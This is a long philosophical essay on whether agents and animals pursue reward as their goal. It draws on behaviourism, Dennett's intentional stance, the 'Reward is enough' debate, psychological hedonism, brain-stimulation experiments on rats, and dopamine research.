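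He compared the law to a diagnosis of tuberculosis. Doctors had to study patients to discover that the bacillus causes the disease, but they can now cite the bacillus to explain why the next patient is ill. Similarly, someone who has found in the maze that seeds are rewarding can predict what the rat will do with a lever. The +1/−1 function for the maze lists only turns, so it can't be used to make that prediction.

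Meehl's reply works for claims about particular rewards, but not for the claim that all behaviour maximises some reward or other, because that claim does not require anyone to identify the reward in advance. Meehl's law, like Thorndike's, is also about which responses recur, so it does not show that the rat is trying to get as many seeds as possible.

### Chomsky and Taylor against the behaviourists

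In 1957 Skinner extended his account of rats and pigeons to human speech. The linguist Noam Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, accepted that "reinforcement" had a clear meaning when a rat pressed a bar for food. He objected that Skinner had stopped identifying reinforcers independently outside the laboratory. According to Skinner, a child who imitates the sound of an aeroplane reinforces himself automatically, and a writer's reinforcement may come from readers centuries later. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had come to stand for "X wants Y", "X likes Y" and other phrases, and hid the differences between them.

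He found the same problem with stimuli. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner would attribute the remark to some subtle property of the painting. But if the person had said "Clashes with the wallpaper" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?", Skinner would have had to name some other property, so we can identify the stimulus only after we hear the response.

Chomsky's criticism also applies to the suggestion that the pianist is still maximising reward because playing well has become rewarding to her. He mentions researchers who work feverishly on papers that no one else will read. Saying that they find the work rewarding tells us only that they want to do it.

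Some of Chomsky's other examples are weaker objections. Monkeys will learn to tell objects apart when their only reward is a 30-second look out of a window. Chomsky says that reinforcement theorists can explain this only by postulating something like a curiosity drive, for which the learning itself is the only evidence. But we could use Meehl's method to look for more evidence, by checking whether the view also gets monkeys to pull a chain and whether it works better as a reward after a day in a bare cage. If both were true, we would have much the same evidence for curiosity as for hunger.

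The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) that when we explain an action by its purpose, we are claiming, roughly, that it happened because the goal required it. Jonathan Bennett later developed this into the formula that an animal with goal G does whatever would bring about G. Suppose a mouse runs along a passage to some cheese. If we flood the passage, the mouse swims, and if we block it, the mouse climbs over. Its muscles do something different each time, but every movement is one that will get it to the cheese. A list of stimuli and responses could include all three cases without showing what they have in common.

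A stone does not fit this formula, though it may seem to have the goal of getting lower. It will stay on a ledge with a raised lip even if moving up a centimetre would let it fall a hundred metres. A mouse that wanted to get down would climb over the lip.

Taylor argued that stimulus-response theories had failed to account for human action, but he did not think he had proved that purposes are irreducible. He considered this an empirical question that the evidence could not yet settle. His view also contrasts less sharply with Skinner's behaviourism, because Skinner already classifies responses by what they achieve, counting any movement that gets the bar down as a bar press. Ringen, in *Explanation, teleology, and operant behaviorism*, finds in Taylor's analysis some limited support for Skinner's claim that this kind of behaviour "is essentially the field of purpose". But Skinner explains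 a press by what followed earlier presses, while Taylor explains it by what the press would bring about now. This difference matters when an animal does the right thing for the first time, because Skinner then has no earlier success to cite.

### Dennett's defence of the law of effect

In one of the essays in *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1978) imagines that a robber demands his wallet. He has never been robbed before, but he hands it over. Skinner has to say that Dennett once received reinforcement for doing something similar in a similar situation. Yet apologising usually worked when people threatened Dennett in the past, and he does not apologise now. The only reason to believe that the earlier reinforcement occurred is that the theory requires it. It is much more natural to say that Dennett wants to stay alive and believes that the robber wants the wallet.

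Yet Dennett also argues that psychology cannot do without the law of effect. Psychologists have to explain intelligence, and they cannot do that by assuming there is something equally intelligent inside the head. Darwin showed how good design can arise without a designer, and the law of effect does the same for learning. An animal responds in more or less arbitrary ways, and the responses that happen to work become more common.

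An animal that learns only by trial and error has to try everything out, which is slow and sometimes fatal. Dennett therefore supposes that some animals have an "inner environment", a part of the brain that selects among possible actions before the animal performs any of them. As the philosopher Karl Popper put it, this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". A mouse, for example, can think of the route past the cat, reject it and take another.

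According to Godfrey-Smith's summary in *Towers and Trees* (2025), Dennett holds that this method, which programmers call generate-and-test, must underlie every adaptive improvement. He argues that a system that learns acquires a new design, and the information in that design has to come from somewhere. If a programmer supplied all of it, the system did not redesign itself. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the design work was done earlier. Otherwise something arbitrary contributed to the new design, and the result will be better than chance only if the system can reject bad contributions.

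Dennett's argument may show where all competence ultimately comes from, but it does not tell us how a particular animal chooses. Suppose a gunner sees his shell land 50 metres short, looks up the correction in a table and raises the barrel. He doesn't generate and test anything. Dennett could reply that whoever compiled the table had to fire test shots. But we can always make this kind of reply by looking further back, if necessary to the evolution of the gunner's brain.

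Selection also requires less than maximising reward. A mouse can select an escape route without scoring any of the candidates, by taking the first one it thinks of that avoids the cat. Spurrett gives a reason to expect something more elaborate in *Affording Affordances*, where he argues that a system of preferences is a good general way for an animal to settle on one of the several things it can usually do. Even if preferences would be useful for this reason, they might consist of a simple ranking.

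### The intentional stance

Suppose two chess programs that learn from experience play each other all night, and no one records the games. A follower of Skinner then has no history from which to predict their moves. But a decent chess player can predict many of them by asking which move would be best, given what the program knows and wants. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, in which we treat something as a rational agent and predict that it will do what makes sense given its beliefs and desires. We can also predict a thing's behaviour from the laws of physics, or from what its designer built it to do. Physics is enough to predict what a stone will do, and we gain nothing by crediting it with desires.

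On Dennett's view, a chess program can be trying to win even if its behaviour has a mechanical explanation, just as a computer can multiply by repeated addition. But finding that the mechanism is too simple can refute a claim about goals. Dennett quotes a story about a *Sphex* wasp that brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to check that all is well. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. One wasp reportedly did this forty times. If she simply wanted the cricket in the burrow, she would have dragged it in.

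Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks that there can be "a good deal of discipline" in deciding which mental states an animal's behaviour supports. Some discipline is necessary because we infer beliefs, desires and rationality together. A mouse that loves cheese and always chooses its best option will behave exactly like one that hates cheese and always chooses its worst. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that we cannot exclude such cases by preferring the simpler description, since the second description is hardly more complicated than the first. We have to assume that the mouse is reasonably rational, as Dennett does, but its behaviour alone can't justify that assumption.

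### "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They accept that for any behaviour, someone could choose a reward signal that would induce it, but they intend their hypothesis to be much stronger, because it concerns simple rewards in a complicated world.

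1. The natural world is so complex that an agent needs perception, memory, planning and other abilities to succeed in it.
2. We can measure success by cumulative reward.
3. So behaviour that maximises even a simple reward in such a world must exhibit these abilities.
4. The most general way to become good at maximising reward is to learn by trial and error.
5. So a powerful enough learner in a rich enough world should acquire most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence.

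A squirrel that wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves about where the nuts are. An agent that gets +1 for every round pebble might study the tides, persuade people to help and eventually found a company. Silver and colleagues offer the last step as a conjecture, and do not guarantee how fast such agents would learn.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and objects that its only support is that the observed solutions are consistent with reward. This is a fair criticism of the squirrel example, since no one first identified the squirrel's reward signal and then predicted that the squirrel would bluff.

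The charge of vagueness is less fair to Silver and colleagues' other main example, AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go. Its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given at the end of each game. Its designers fixed the reward in advance, and the program discovered openings that human players had not found. It also mastered chess and shogi with the same method. The experiment could have failed, so here reward is more than a redescription of what the program did. This is the best reply to the charge, but it supports the causal claim that training on a simple signal can produce sophisticated abilities. One signal may not be enough, as Vamplew and colleagues argue, but the causal claim would be almost as interesting if three or four were needed.

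Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, attacks the third step. Silver and colleagues claim that a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness must be able to recognise utensils, predict mess from conversation and encourage children to be tidier. Glukhov replies that it might instead destroy the utensils, the pets and the family. This shows that cleanliness is a bad description of what the family wants, but not that the robot would be stupid, since getting rid of a family might take considerable intelligence. A better counterexample would be a robot that locks the kitchen door, since that keeps the room clean and requires almost no abilities. So whether a simple reward requires intelligence depends on whether there is an easy way to get it. Silver and colleagues could make locking the door useless by having a person inspect the kitchen and withhold reward if no one can cook there, but then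 the reward would depend largely on the inspector's judgement.

Glukhov also argues that the typical innovator can expect little or no reward, because most of the benefits go to other people. One can add "calling" and "personal fulfilment" to the innovator's reward, but after enough additions it becomes impossible to say what innovators are maximising. This is Chomsky's objection again, and Glukhov regards "reward is enough" as a new version of behaviourism. Silver and colleagues say that reinforcement learning differs from behaviourism because the agent can construct and use an internal state. Glukhov answers that Skinner never denied that organisms have internal states, but only thought them less important than the organism's history. Glukhov is right about Skinner, but the importance given to internal states matters, because an agent that can build a map and plan with it has a way to do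 the right thing the first time, which Skinner found hard to explain.

Slides from a McGill University course present the paper as a thought experiment about whether the pursuit of reward could be a single way to formulate the whole problem of intelligence. On this reading, the hypothesis is a proposal about how to organise research, and we should judge it by whether it helps people build intelligent machines. It might do that and still tell us little about goals. If an agent learned to run a pebble company because it got +1 for every pebble, we would still have to find out whether it wanted pebbles, reward signals or a thriving company.

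### Does it depend on how we look at it?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote "Reward is enough", accept that we can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. They conclude that a system is an agent only relative to a "reference frame". They use a standard definition, on which an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that we can apply each of these conditions only after making a further choice.

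For example, when a man feels his way with a stick, we can count the stick as part of him or as part of his surroundings. If a machine follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, we can call it adaptive because its outputs vary, or not adaptive because the rule never changes. We can say that a broken thermostat whose output never changes has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, we need a principle that separates them from meaningful ones. A reference frame consists of a choice on each of the four points. The argument is informal, and Abel, Barreto and colleagues leave a precise definition of frames and a proof to future work.

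They are right that we cannot infer goals from behaviour alone, but it does not follow that the choice of principle is arbitrary, as they claim. Whether a man is tall depends on whom we compare him with, yet some men are tall by any sensible comparison. Likewise, a mouse may be an agent in every frame that anyone has a good reason to use. An agent must also meet all four conditions at once. The broken thermostat may count as having a goal, but its output stays the same when we open a window, so it hardly adapts to that goal. To count it as an agent, we would need a lenient standard for adaptation as well as for goals.

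### What would make the description true?

One way to limit which reward functions count is to prefer simple ones. This excludes the +1/−1 function when the policy is complicated, because the function is then just as complicated. But the simplest function gives 0 for everything, and every policy maximises it. A standard remedy, which Abel, Barreto and colleagues mention, is the principle of maximum entropy. In effect, we assume that the agent behaves as randomly as its rewards allow, so it usually takes the better options but sometimes takes the others.

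Suppose a mouse can take any of four routes, and the probability that it takes a given route is proportional to e to the power of that route's reward. It takes the route with the cheese ten times in a row. If all four routes have a reward of 0, the probability of this run is about one in a million. If the cheese route has a reward of 3 and the others have 0, the mouse will take it 87 per cent of the time, and the probability of ten in a row is about 25 per cent. The run is therefore strong evidence against a reward of 0 for every route.

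But a simple description that fits well need not describe a goal. When light passes from air into water, it bends so that it takes the fastest path between its start and end points. This description is simple, accurate and useful to lens designers, but nobody thinks the light has a goal of arriving quickly.

A stronger test is whether the agent still succeeds in new environments. We infer a reward function from what the agent does in one setting, then change the setting but keep the function the same. Meehl's Martian does this with the seeds, and Taylor's account suggests what to look for. The light stops at a wall, the stone stays on its ledge and the wasp goes back to check her burrow, but the mouse finds another way to the cheese. Success is a matter of degree, since a working thermostat can cope with an open window but not with a broken boiler. The test can also miss real goals. A mouse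 may look for cheese in the wrong place, and a paralysed man may want water but do nothing to get it. We can allow for this by adding false beliefs and physical limits to our description, but we need independent evidence for these too, or the description will again fit any behaviour.

The most demanding condition is that a quantity inside the agent represents the reward or value of its options and causes it to choose the better one. If we could alter only this quantity, the choice should change. Neuroscientists have looked for such quantities in animals' brains. A thermostat does not have one, since its metal strip does not compare options.

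A robot mouse could contain an enormous table in which its maker has listed, for each of a trillion situations, what a mouse that wanted cheese would do. The robot would succeed in any new environment that its maker foresaw. Dennett's intentional stance would work well on it, at least until someone discovered the table. But a realist about goals thinks there is a fact about what the robot wants, whether or not it is useful to describe it as wanting anything. Such a realist may well think that the robot wants nothing, and that only its maker was thinking about cheese.

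A realist about goals still does not have to believe in an inner reward. Suppose one robot gives every route a score and takes the route with the highest score. Another has a map with the cheese marked on it, works backwards from the cheese to find a route to its own position, and then takes that route. In a maze with only one open route, both robots take it, and if we block that route and open another, both find the new one. If either of them wants the cheese, it is hard to see why the other does not. We can describe both as maximising reward, but only the first contains a quantity that it maximises. A realist who thinks that having a goal is the same as maximising reward therefore has to say either that the second robot has no goal or that it contains a hidden score.

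## Is reward what an agent wants, or what made it want other things?

Suppose we find a reward signal in a mouse's brain and can show that it trained the mouse to walk to the feeder. The causal claim is then true of the mouse, but it doesn't follow that the mouse wants the signal and wants cheese only as a means to it. If every agent wanted its reward signal in this way, all goals would ultimately be goals of getting reward, and the constitutive claim would look much stronger.

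Philosophers have argued about a similar inference since the eighteenth century, with pleasure in place of the reward signal. Psychological hedonism is the view that people want only their own pleasure and the absence of pain for their own sake. A hedonist such as Jeremy Bentham can accept that a man wants a new watch, but thinks he wants it only because he expects it to bring him pleasure or spare him pain.

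A defender of the constitutive claim could say that wanting cheese consists in maximising a reward signal that responds to cheese, in which case the mouse wants the cheese and not the signal. She would then need a theory of how reward gives desires their objects. The view that every agent really wants reward needs no such theory, but it faces the same objections as hedonism.

### Butler's stone

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from the English clergyman Joseph Butler's *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, published in 1726. We enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone, and Butler thought this would be impossible if we had no more appetite for food than for stones. So the pleasure depends on a desire for the food itself. A general wish to be happy gives us nothing to do unless we also want other things, because happiness consists in getting them. Butler also argued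 that hatred is no more self-interested than love, since people rush to certain ruin to destroy an enemy as well as to save a friend.

Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, applies the argument to a story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln was telling a fellow passenger on a coach that all men are selfish when he saw some piglets about to drown in a slough. He stopped the coach and lifted them out. When the passenger asked how that was selfish, Lincoln replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the sow worrying. Feinberg answers that rescuing the pigs could not have given Lincoln peace of mind unless he already cared about them. Feinberg also imagines a man, Jones, who wants only to be happy and has no interest in knowledge, nature, art, sport, work or other people, and it is hard to think of anything that would make him happy.

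A reward function that responded only to reward would have the same problem as Jones, because nothing could trigger the first reward signal. It has to respond to something else, such as cheese, but this does not show that the agent wants cheese for its own sake.

The philosopher Elliott Sober made this point against Butler. Sober (1992) argued that Butler's premises are about what people want, whereas hedonism is about why they want it. With the biologist David Sloan Wilson, he later set out the hedonist's account as a causal chain, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* reproduces:

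ultimate desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

The pleasure of eating depends on a desire for food, as Butler says, but that desire depends on an earlier desire for pleasure. Similarly, Lincoln may have wanted the pigs out of the mud only because he knew he would feel bad if he left them there. Feinberg could ask why he would feel bad if he did not care about them. But the squealing of piglets can upset someone who does not care about them, just as a car alarm can.

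Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, examines how Lord Kames, an eighteenth-century Scottish judge, tried to close this gap. Kames argued that a good deed pleases us only if we already want to do it. Until we want to, we can't expect any pleasure from it, so expecting pleasure can't be what makes us want to do it. Tilley replies that we can expect pleasure from something before we want it. A man who has no wish to visit lonely neighbours may hear from a friend he trusts that it is surprisingly enjoyable, and this may make him want to try.

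Tilley still finds a use for Butler's premise. People often reason that since we normally feel pleasure when we get what we want, pleasure must be what we wanted. If Butler is right, a better explanation in many cases is that we feel pleasure because we got what we wanted. Feinberg makes a similar point with an example from William James. An ocean liner burns coal all the way across the Atlantic, but the purpose of the voyage is not to burn coal. In the same way, a reward signal might accompany everything the mouse achieves without being what the mouse is trying to achieve.

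But Butler's premise is less secure for reward signals than for pleasure. A newborn mouse could get a reward signal from its first taste of sugar without ever having wanted sugar. Tilley allows that some pleasures, such as feeling a cool breeze, don't require an earlier desire either. So someone who thinks reward comes before desire can accept what Butler says about adults and still ask how they came to want things.

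### Morillo's reward events

In 1990 the philosopher Carolyn Morillo defended a version of hedonism with evidence from neuroscience, most of it about rats. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that our ultimate desires are for "reward events" in the brain, which we find intrinsically satisfying. She admitted that this was highly speculative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets out Morillo's argument. Desires explain actions, so a desire must be distinct from the action it explains. Morillo identified episodes of pleasure with the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system. Together with beliefs, these releases cause us to act. Since episodes of pleasure therefore do what desires are supposed to do, Morillo concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure.

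The reward system is active when animals feel pleasure, and stimulating it with drugs or electrodes can cause pleasure, which supports identifying reward with pleasure. But the philosopher Timothy Schroeder pointed out that we would expect the same evidence if the system were only one of the usual causes of pleasure. Some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the reward system, and rats still seem to enjoy tastes after researchers have destroyed their reward systems. These findings, and later experiments that separate wanting something from liking it, suggest that Schroeder is right.

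Even if Morillo were right about the brain, it would not follow that pleasure is what we want. Suppose a woman's desire for tea is a burst of dopamine that makes her put the kettle on. Tea may still be what would satisfy her. Her belief that it is raining is presumably a pattern of electrical activity, but it is a belief about the weather, not electricity. Morillo also needs to show that we pursue these bursts because they satisfy us, and we can't establish that by locating desires in the brain.

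### Taking pleasure in a thought

A woman imagines visiting her sister in Lisbon. The thought pleases her, and she books a flight. That pleasure helped cause her decision, but she already had it before she booked. If it had been her aim, she could have kept imagining the visit without buying a ticket.

Carruthers (2023) argues in *Human Motives* that feelings like this steer our choices, but that hedonism is still false. His account in *Pleasure and Desire* is that when we imagine doing something, networks in the brain that assess value respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. This response becomes part of how we represent the outcome, and to desire the outcome is to represent it in this way. Carruthers accepts that hedonism would follow if pleasure were an intrinsically good quality of experience. But he thinks pleasure represents its object as good, much as a visual experience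 represents a tomato as red. On this view, the woman chooses the visit to Lisbon because the visit itself seems good to her. This leaves room for altruism and for acting out of duty.

Carruthers also says these representations are, in effect, representations of future pleasant events, which sounds rather like hedonism again. He could reply that someone who picks the reddest tomato is guided by how it looks, but wants a ripe tomato, not an experience of red. This reply seems good, but it depends on his theory of what pleasure represents. A hedonist who thinks pleasure is simply a nice feeling can say that the woman books the flight because she expects to have that feeling in Lisbon.

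In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies defines desire in terms of pleasure. To desire something is to be disposed to be pleased by what you imagine when you imagine having it, or displeased when you imagine not having it. Smithies gives the example of Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, who feels pleasure when she imagines that Demetrius loves her and is pained that he does not. The definition is about imagining having something rather than actually getting it, because some desires would vanish if we expected to satisfy them. A woman might want to see an obscure sport again but lose interest as soon as she believed she would have the chance.

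This is not psychological hedonism, because what Helena wants is for Demetrius to love her. As Smithies notes, parents can take pleasure in caring for their children without doing it for the pleasure. So even if pleasure were part of the definition of desire, we could still want things other than pleasure.

Smithies's theory is less plausible for goals than for desires. Suppose a man spends a year getting his neighbour's roof mended because he thinks he ought to, and takes no pleasure in the thought of it. Smithies would say that he acts on a belief about what is right, without any desire to do it. Even if that is right, getting the roof mended was still his goal. The unpublished paper *Liking versus Wanting* describes addicts who make elaborate plans to get a drug that they neither enjoy nor expect to enjoy. It concludes that the brain can adopt a goal without any pleasure in the prospect.

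### What triggers a movement and what shaped it

Sober says that hedonism is about why people want things, but "why" can refer to a further aim or to a past cause. A man may want a ladder because he wants to clean the gutters, which is a further aim. He may also want to live by the sea because he had happy holidays there as a child. Those holidays caused his desire, but they are not what he hopes to achieve by living there.

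Fred Dretske drew a related distinction in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) between triggering causes, which make something happen now, and structuring causes, which set up the arrangement that gives the trigger its effect. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press triggers the ring, but it rings a bell instead of turning on a lamp because an electrician wired the button that way.

Dretske applied this distinction to learning. Suppose something in the mouse's brain becomes active whenever the tone sounds. At first this activity has no particular effect on the mouse's legs. But walking brings cheese, the reward strengthens the connection between the activity and walking, and after a while the tone makes the mouse walk. The tone is the triggering cause of each walk, while the earlier rewards are structuring causes, since they explain why the mouse responds by walking rather than by washing its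 face. The mouse keeps walking to the feeder even after its values have settled and it has nothing more to learn.

The rewards that shaped the mouse are in the past, so it is not trying to bring them about. Anyone who thinks the mouse wants reward must show that it walks in order to get the next signal, and its past rewards do not show this. Dretske's own account is closer to Butler's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that an animal's desires determine which outcomes drive its learning. On this view, cheese can reward the mouse because the mouse wants cheese.

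In 1964 the philosopher Michael Slote suggested that behaviourist theories of learning might support the opposite conclusion. These theories held that we start with a few unlearned drives, such as hunger and thirst, and acquire all our other motives through reinforcement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Slote's main evidence was that a learned desire dies out if it no longer leads to any of the basic rewards. He argued that if a concern for other people dies out in this way, it was only ever a means to those rewards.

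A desire can depend on reward without being a desire for reward. Suppose a pianist's parents praised her playing when she was a girl, and she slowly lost interest after the praise stopped. This would suggest that praise had helped sustain her desire to play. But if she had wanted only praise, she would have had no reason to play once she knew there would be no more of it.

On Dretske's distinction, reward could still have made the mouse want reward. Suppose two mice have the same training, but one learns to do whatever brings cheese and the other learns to do whatever brings the reward signal. The structuring causes are the same, and the mice behave identically as long as the cheese and the signal occur together.

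### Selected for fitness

Evolution shows that what produced a desire can differ from what the desire is for. We get thirsty because our ancestors had more surviving children if they drank when they needed to. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a thirsty person wants water, not the spread of their genes. Likewise, a couple who use contraception are not making a mistake about how to get what they want, even though their interest in sex evolved because it led to children.

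Selection can also produce a desire for the thing it selects for. Some men want as many biological children as possible, and a few have fathered hundreds by donating sperm. But most people are not like this, and our distant ancestors could not have been, because they had no concept of genes or fitness.

Nothing in a gazelle's brain registers its fitness, such as how many grandchildren it will have, so the gazelle can't learn to pursue it. A reward signal, by contrast, occurs inside the brain many times a day, and an animal might learn to predict it and seek it out. The parallel with evolution therefore shows that selecting for one thing can produce an agent that wants another, but not how often reward has this result.

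Sober and Wilson argue that evolution is unlikely to have made us hedonists. A mother who ultimately wants only pleasure will help her child only if she believes helping will bring her more pleasure than the alternatives. If she lacks that belief, or discovers it is false, the child may die. A mother who ultimately wants to help her child doesn't need the belief, so she will help more reliably. This is plausible, but the philosophers Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder reply that evolution could have made the belief innate and very hard to lose, in which case a hedonistic mother would be just as reliable.

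### A rat with an electrode

We can test whether an agent wants the outcome or the signal by offering it the signal without the outcome. Computer scientists call it wireheading when an agent produces its reward signal directly instead of bringing about the outcome that normally triggers it. The name refers to wires in the brain, and the first experiments of this kind were on rats.

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, reported an experiment on 15 rats with electrodes implanted in their brains. They put each rat in a box with a lever that sent a small current through its electrode while the rat held it down. The lever brought no food or water. They compared how often each rat pressed with the current on and with it off. One rat, with an electrode in the septal area, deep in the front part of the brain, pressed about 742 times an hour with the current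 on and hardly at all with it off. In 12 hours of testing it stimulated itself more than 7,500 times. Electrodes in some other places had little effect or made the rats avoid the lever.

In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy made hungry rats choose between brain stimulation and food. For one hour a day, the rats had access to two levers, one for each. Some spent so much of the hour stimulating themselves that they starved.

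These experiments are strong evidence for the causal claim, because the current shaped the rats' behaviour without producing any of the outcomes that normally reward a rat. It is less clear that the rats wanted the signal, since the law of effect could account for the pressing even if they were not trying to get anything. The rats that starved also may not have understood that they were giving up food they needed, unlike a person who knows exactly what each lever does and prefers the current.

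The current may also have given the rats a new urge. *Liking versus Wanting* discusses older studies of people who could stimulate their own brains by pressing a button. Some pressed it almost continually but, on a later reading of the studies, showed little sign of enjoyment and mainly felt an urge to press again. This reading may not fit everyone, since Robert Heath, who carried out some of the studies, described one of his patients as euphoric. But if stimulation creates new urges, the rats' pressing is little evidence of what they wanted before. Similarly, a man who becomes addicted to heroin wants heroin, but this doesn't show that he had always wanted its effects from his marriage and his job.

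Whether the electrode gives the rat any reward depends on what "reward" means. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, considers Andrew Barto's suggestion that the learning agent is like a little person inside the brain who receives reward signals from the rest of the brain. On this view, brain stimulation could produce a life with a great deal of reward. But if reward consists of outcomes such as food and company, the rat at the lever gets none, and its brain is responding to a false signal. So "reward" must mean the signal if the electrode is to support the claim that agents want reward.

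### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought that most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to write the novel, not just feel as if we were writing it. He thought we also want to be a certain kind of person and to be in touch with something real.

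The experience machine is a better test than the electrode because the person choosing understands the choice. Hedonism says that people never ultimately want anything but pleasure, so one person who refuses because they want something else would refute it. Agreeing to plug in shows only that someone wants pleasure more than whatever they would give up.

But people may refuse for other reasons. They may doubt that the machine will work, find the tank disgusting, or have a status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are. To test for this bias, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the story. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along because of a mistake, and to say whether they would stay or return to reality. He told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison,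 and a third that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

| Real life outside the machine | Would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Not described | 46% |
| Prisoner | 87% |
| Multimillionaire artist | 50% |

If contact with reality had mattered more to these students than anything else, nearly all of them would have left. Many of Nozick's readers may therefore refuse the machine partly because they prefer the life they have. But the results don't support hedonism either. When De Brigard said nothing about the life outside, 54 per cent would still have left, although status quo bias should have made them want to stay. Half would also have turned down a life of luxury in Monaco, which someone who wanted only pleasure would be unlikely to do. This suggests that people care about reality, comfort and the life they know, and weigh them differently.

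These were choices in imaginary cases, and people may be wrong about what they would do. The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested a real choice in 1981. Students watched "Elaine", an actor posing as another student, apparently getting painful electric shocks, and then had the chance to take her place. No one really got a shock. Among the students who could leave after watching two rounds, 91 per cent of those the experimenters had led to feel empathy for Elaine offered to take her place, compared with 18 per cent of those who felt less empathy. If the students who felt more empathy had only wanted to stop feeling upset, leaving would have been much easier.

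A hedonist could reply that these people helped because they expected to feel guilty otherwise. In later experiments, Batson gave people a good excuse for not helping, which should have reduced their guilt, but those who felt empathy still tended to help. The hedonist can then suggest another feeling they were trying to get or avoid. Each suggestion is testable, but if she makes a new one whenever the last fails, hedonism starts to look like the claim that people do whatever they find rewarding.

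Someone who thinks that people maximise reward has a better reply. A reinforcement learner chooses by the values it has learned, and these can differ from the reward it would get. A woman who has learned to value her friends may put a low value on floating in a tank, even if the tank would give her far more reward. So her refusal is compatible with the view that reward taught her everything she values. But she may also believe that the tank would give her more reward, and refuse because her friends would not be there. A defender of reward could say that she does not really believe the tank would give her more, or that the belief has no influence on her choice. If the belief does influence her choice, and she would still refuse however certain she was about the reward, then she wants her friends rather than reward.

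## What do experiments on animals show about goals and reward?

When a hungry rat presses a lever for food, the food it got from earlier presses has almost certainly made it more likely to press. It is harder to tell whether the rat also presses in order to get food, because a rat that repeats whatever brought food before usually behaves the same way as a rat that wants food. Experimenters can separate the two explanations by changing something between training and test, such as making the food disgusting or providing it without a lever press. Neuroscience, though, has given reward-based explanations support that Thorndike and Skinner never had.

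### Dopamine and the search for something better

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain release dopamine into the frontal cortex and the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions. In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from these neurons while monkeys drank drops of juice. The neurons fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a light predicted juice, the neurons fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice failed to come, they briefly stopped firing at the moment it was due. The prediction errors of the mouse with the cheese followed the same pattern.

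Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, argues that these signals drive animals towards the best rewards they can get. Suppose a mouse expects 2 seeds and finds 5. The prediction error is 3, which raises the mouse's prediction. Once the mouse expects 5 seeds, another 5 produce no error, and it would need to find 8 to produce an error of 3 again. The self-stimulation experiments show that animals repeat whatever excites their dopamine neurons, so Schultz concludes that they will keep looking for better rewards. A disappointing reward lowers the prediction, which makes the next positive error easier to get, and the animal again moves towards better rewards until it can find none.

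There is good evidence that the dopamine signal drives learning. If experimenters artificially stimulate an animal's dopamine neurons after a cue, the neurons start to respond to the cue itself. If the experimenters then leave out the stimulation, the neurons stop firing at the time it would have come, as they do when expected juice fails to arrive.

It is less clear that animals seek the signal. A feeder that always gives 10 seeds soon produces no error, while one that gives 0 or 2 at random produces an error of +1 half the time. A mouse that wanted positive errors might prefer the second feeder. Schultz considers a similar case and replies that the small, risky reward will not acquire a higher predicted value than the large, safe one, so the animal will eventually choose the large one. That seems right, but it means the animal chooses by predicted value, and errors matter because the animal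 learned those values from them. Schultz also says that he will always choose a good piece of chocolate, even if it is no better than he predicted.

The mechanism also doesn't guarantee the best reward. A mouse that settles for the patch with 5 seeds may never discover the one with 8, because the signal helps the mouse learn from what it finds, but something else has to make it explore.

Schultz also let monkeys choose between a guaranteed amount of juice and a gamble between two equally likely amounts, and worked out from their choices how much each amount was worth to them. He then used three gambles in which the larger prize was always 0.15 millilitres above the gamble's average. The dopamine response to winning was greatest in the range of amounts where extra juice made the most difference to the monkeys' choices. So the neurons seem to track how much the juice is worth to the monkey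 rather than its volume.

He also reports that monkeys' choices satisfy completeness, transitivity and continuity, three of the four axioms of expected utility. *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* explains that continuity matters because it ensures that no option is infinitely better than another, so each can have a finite value.

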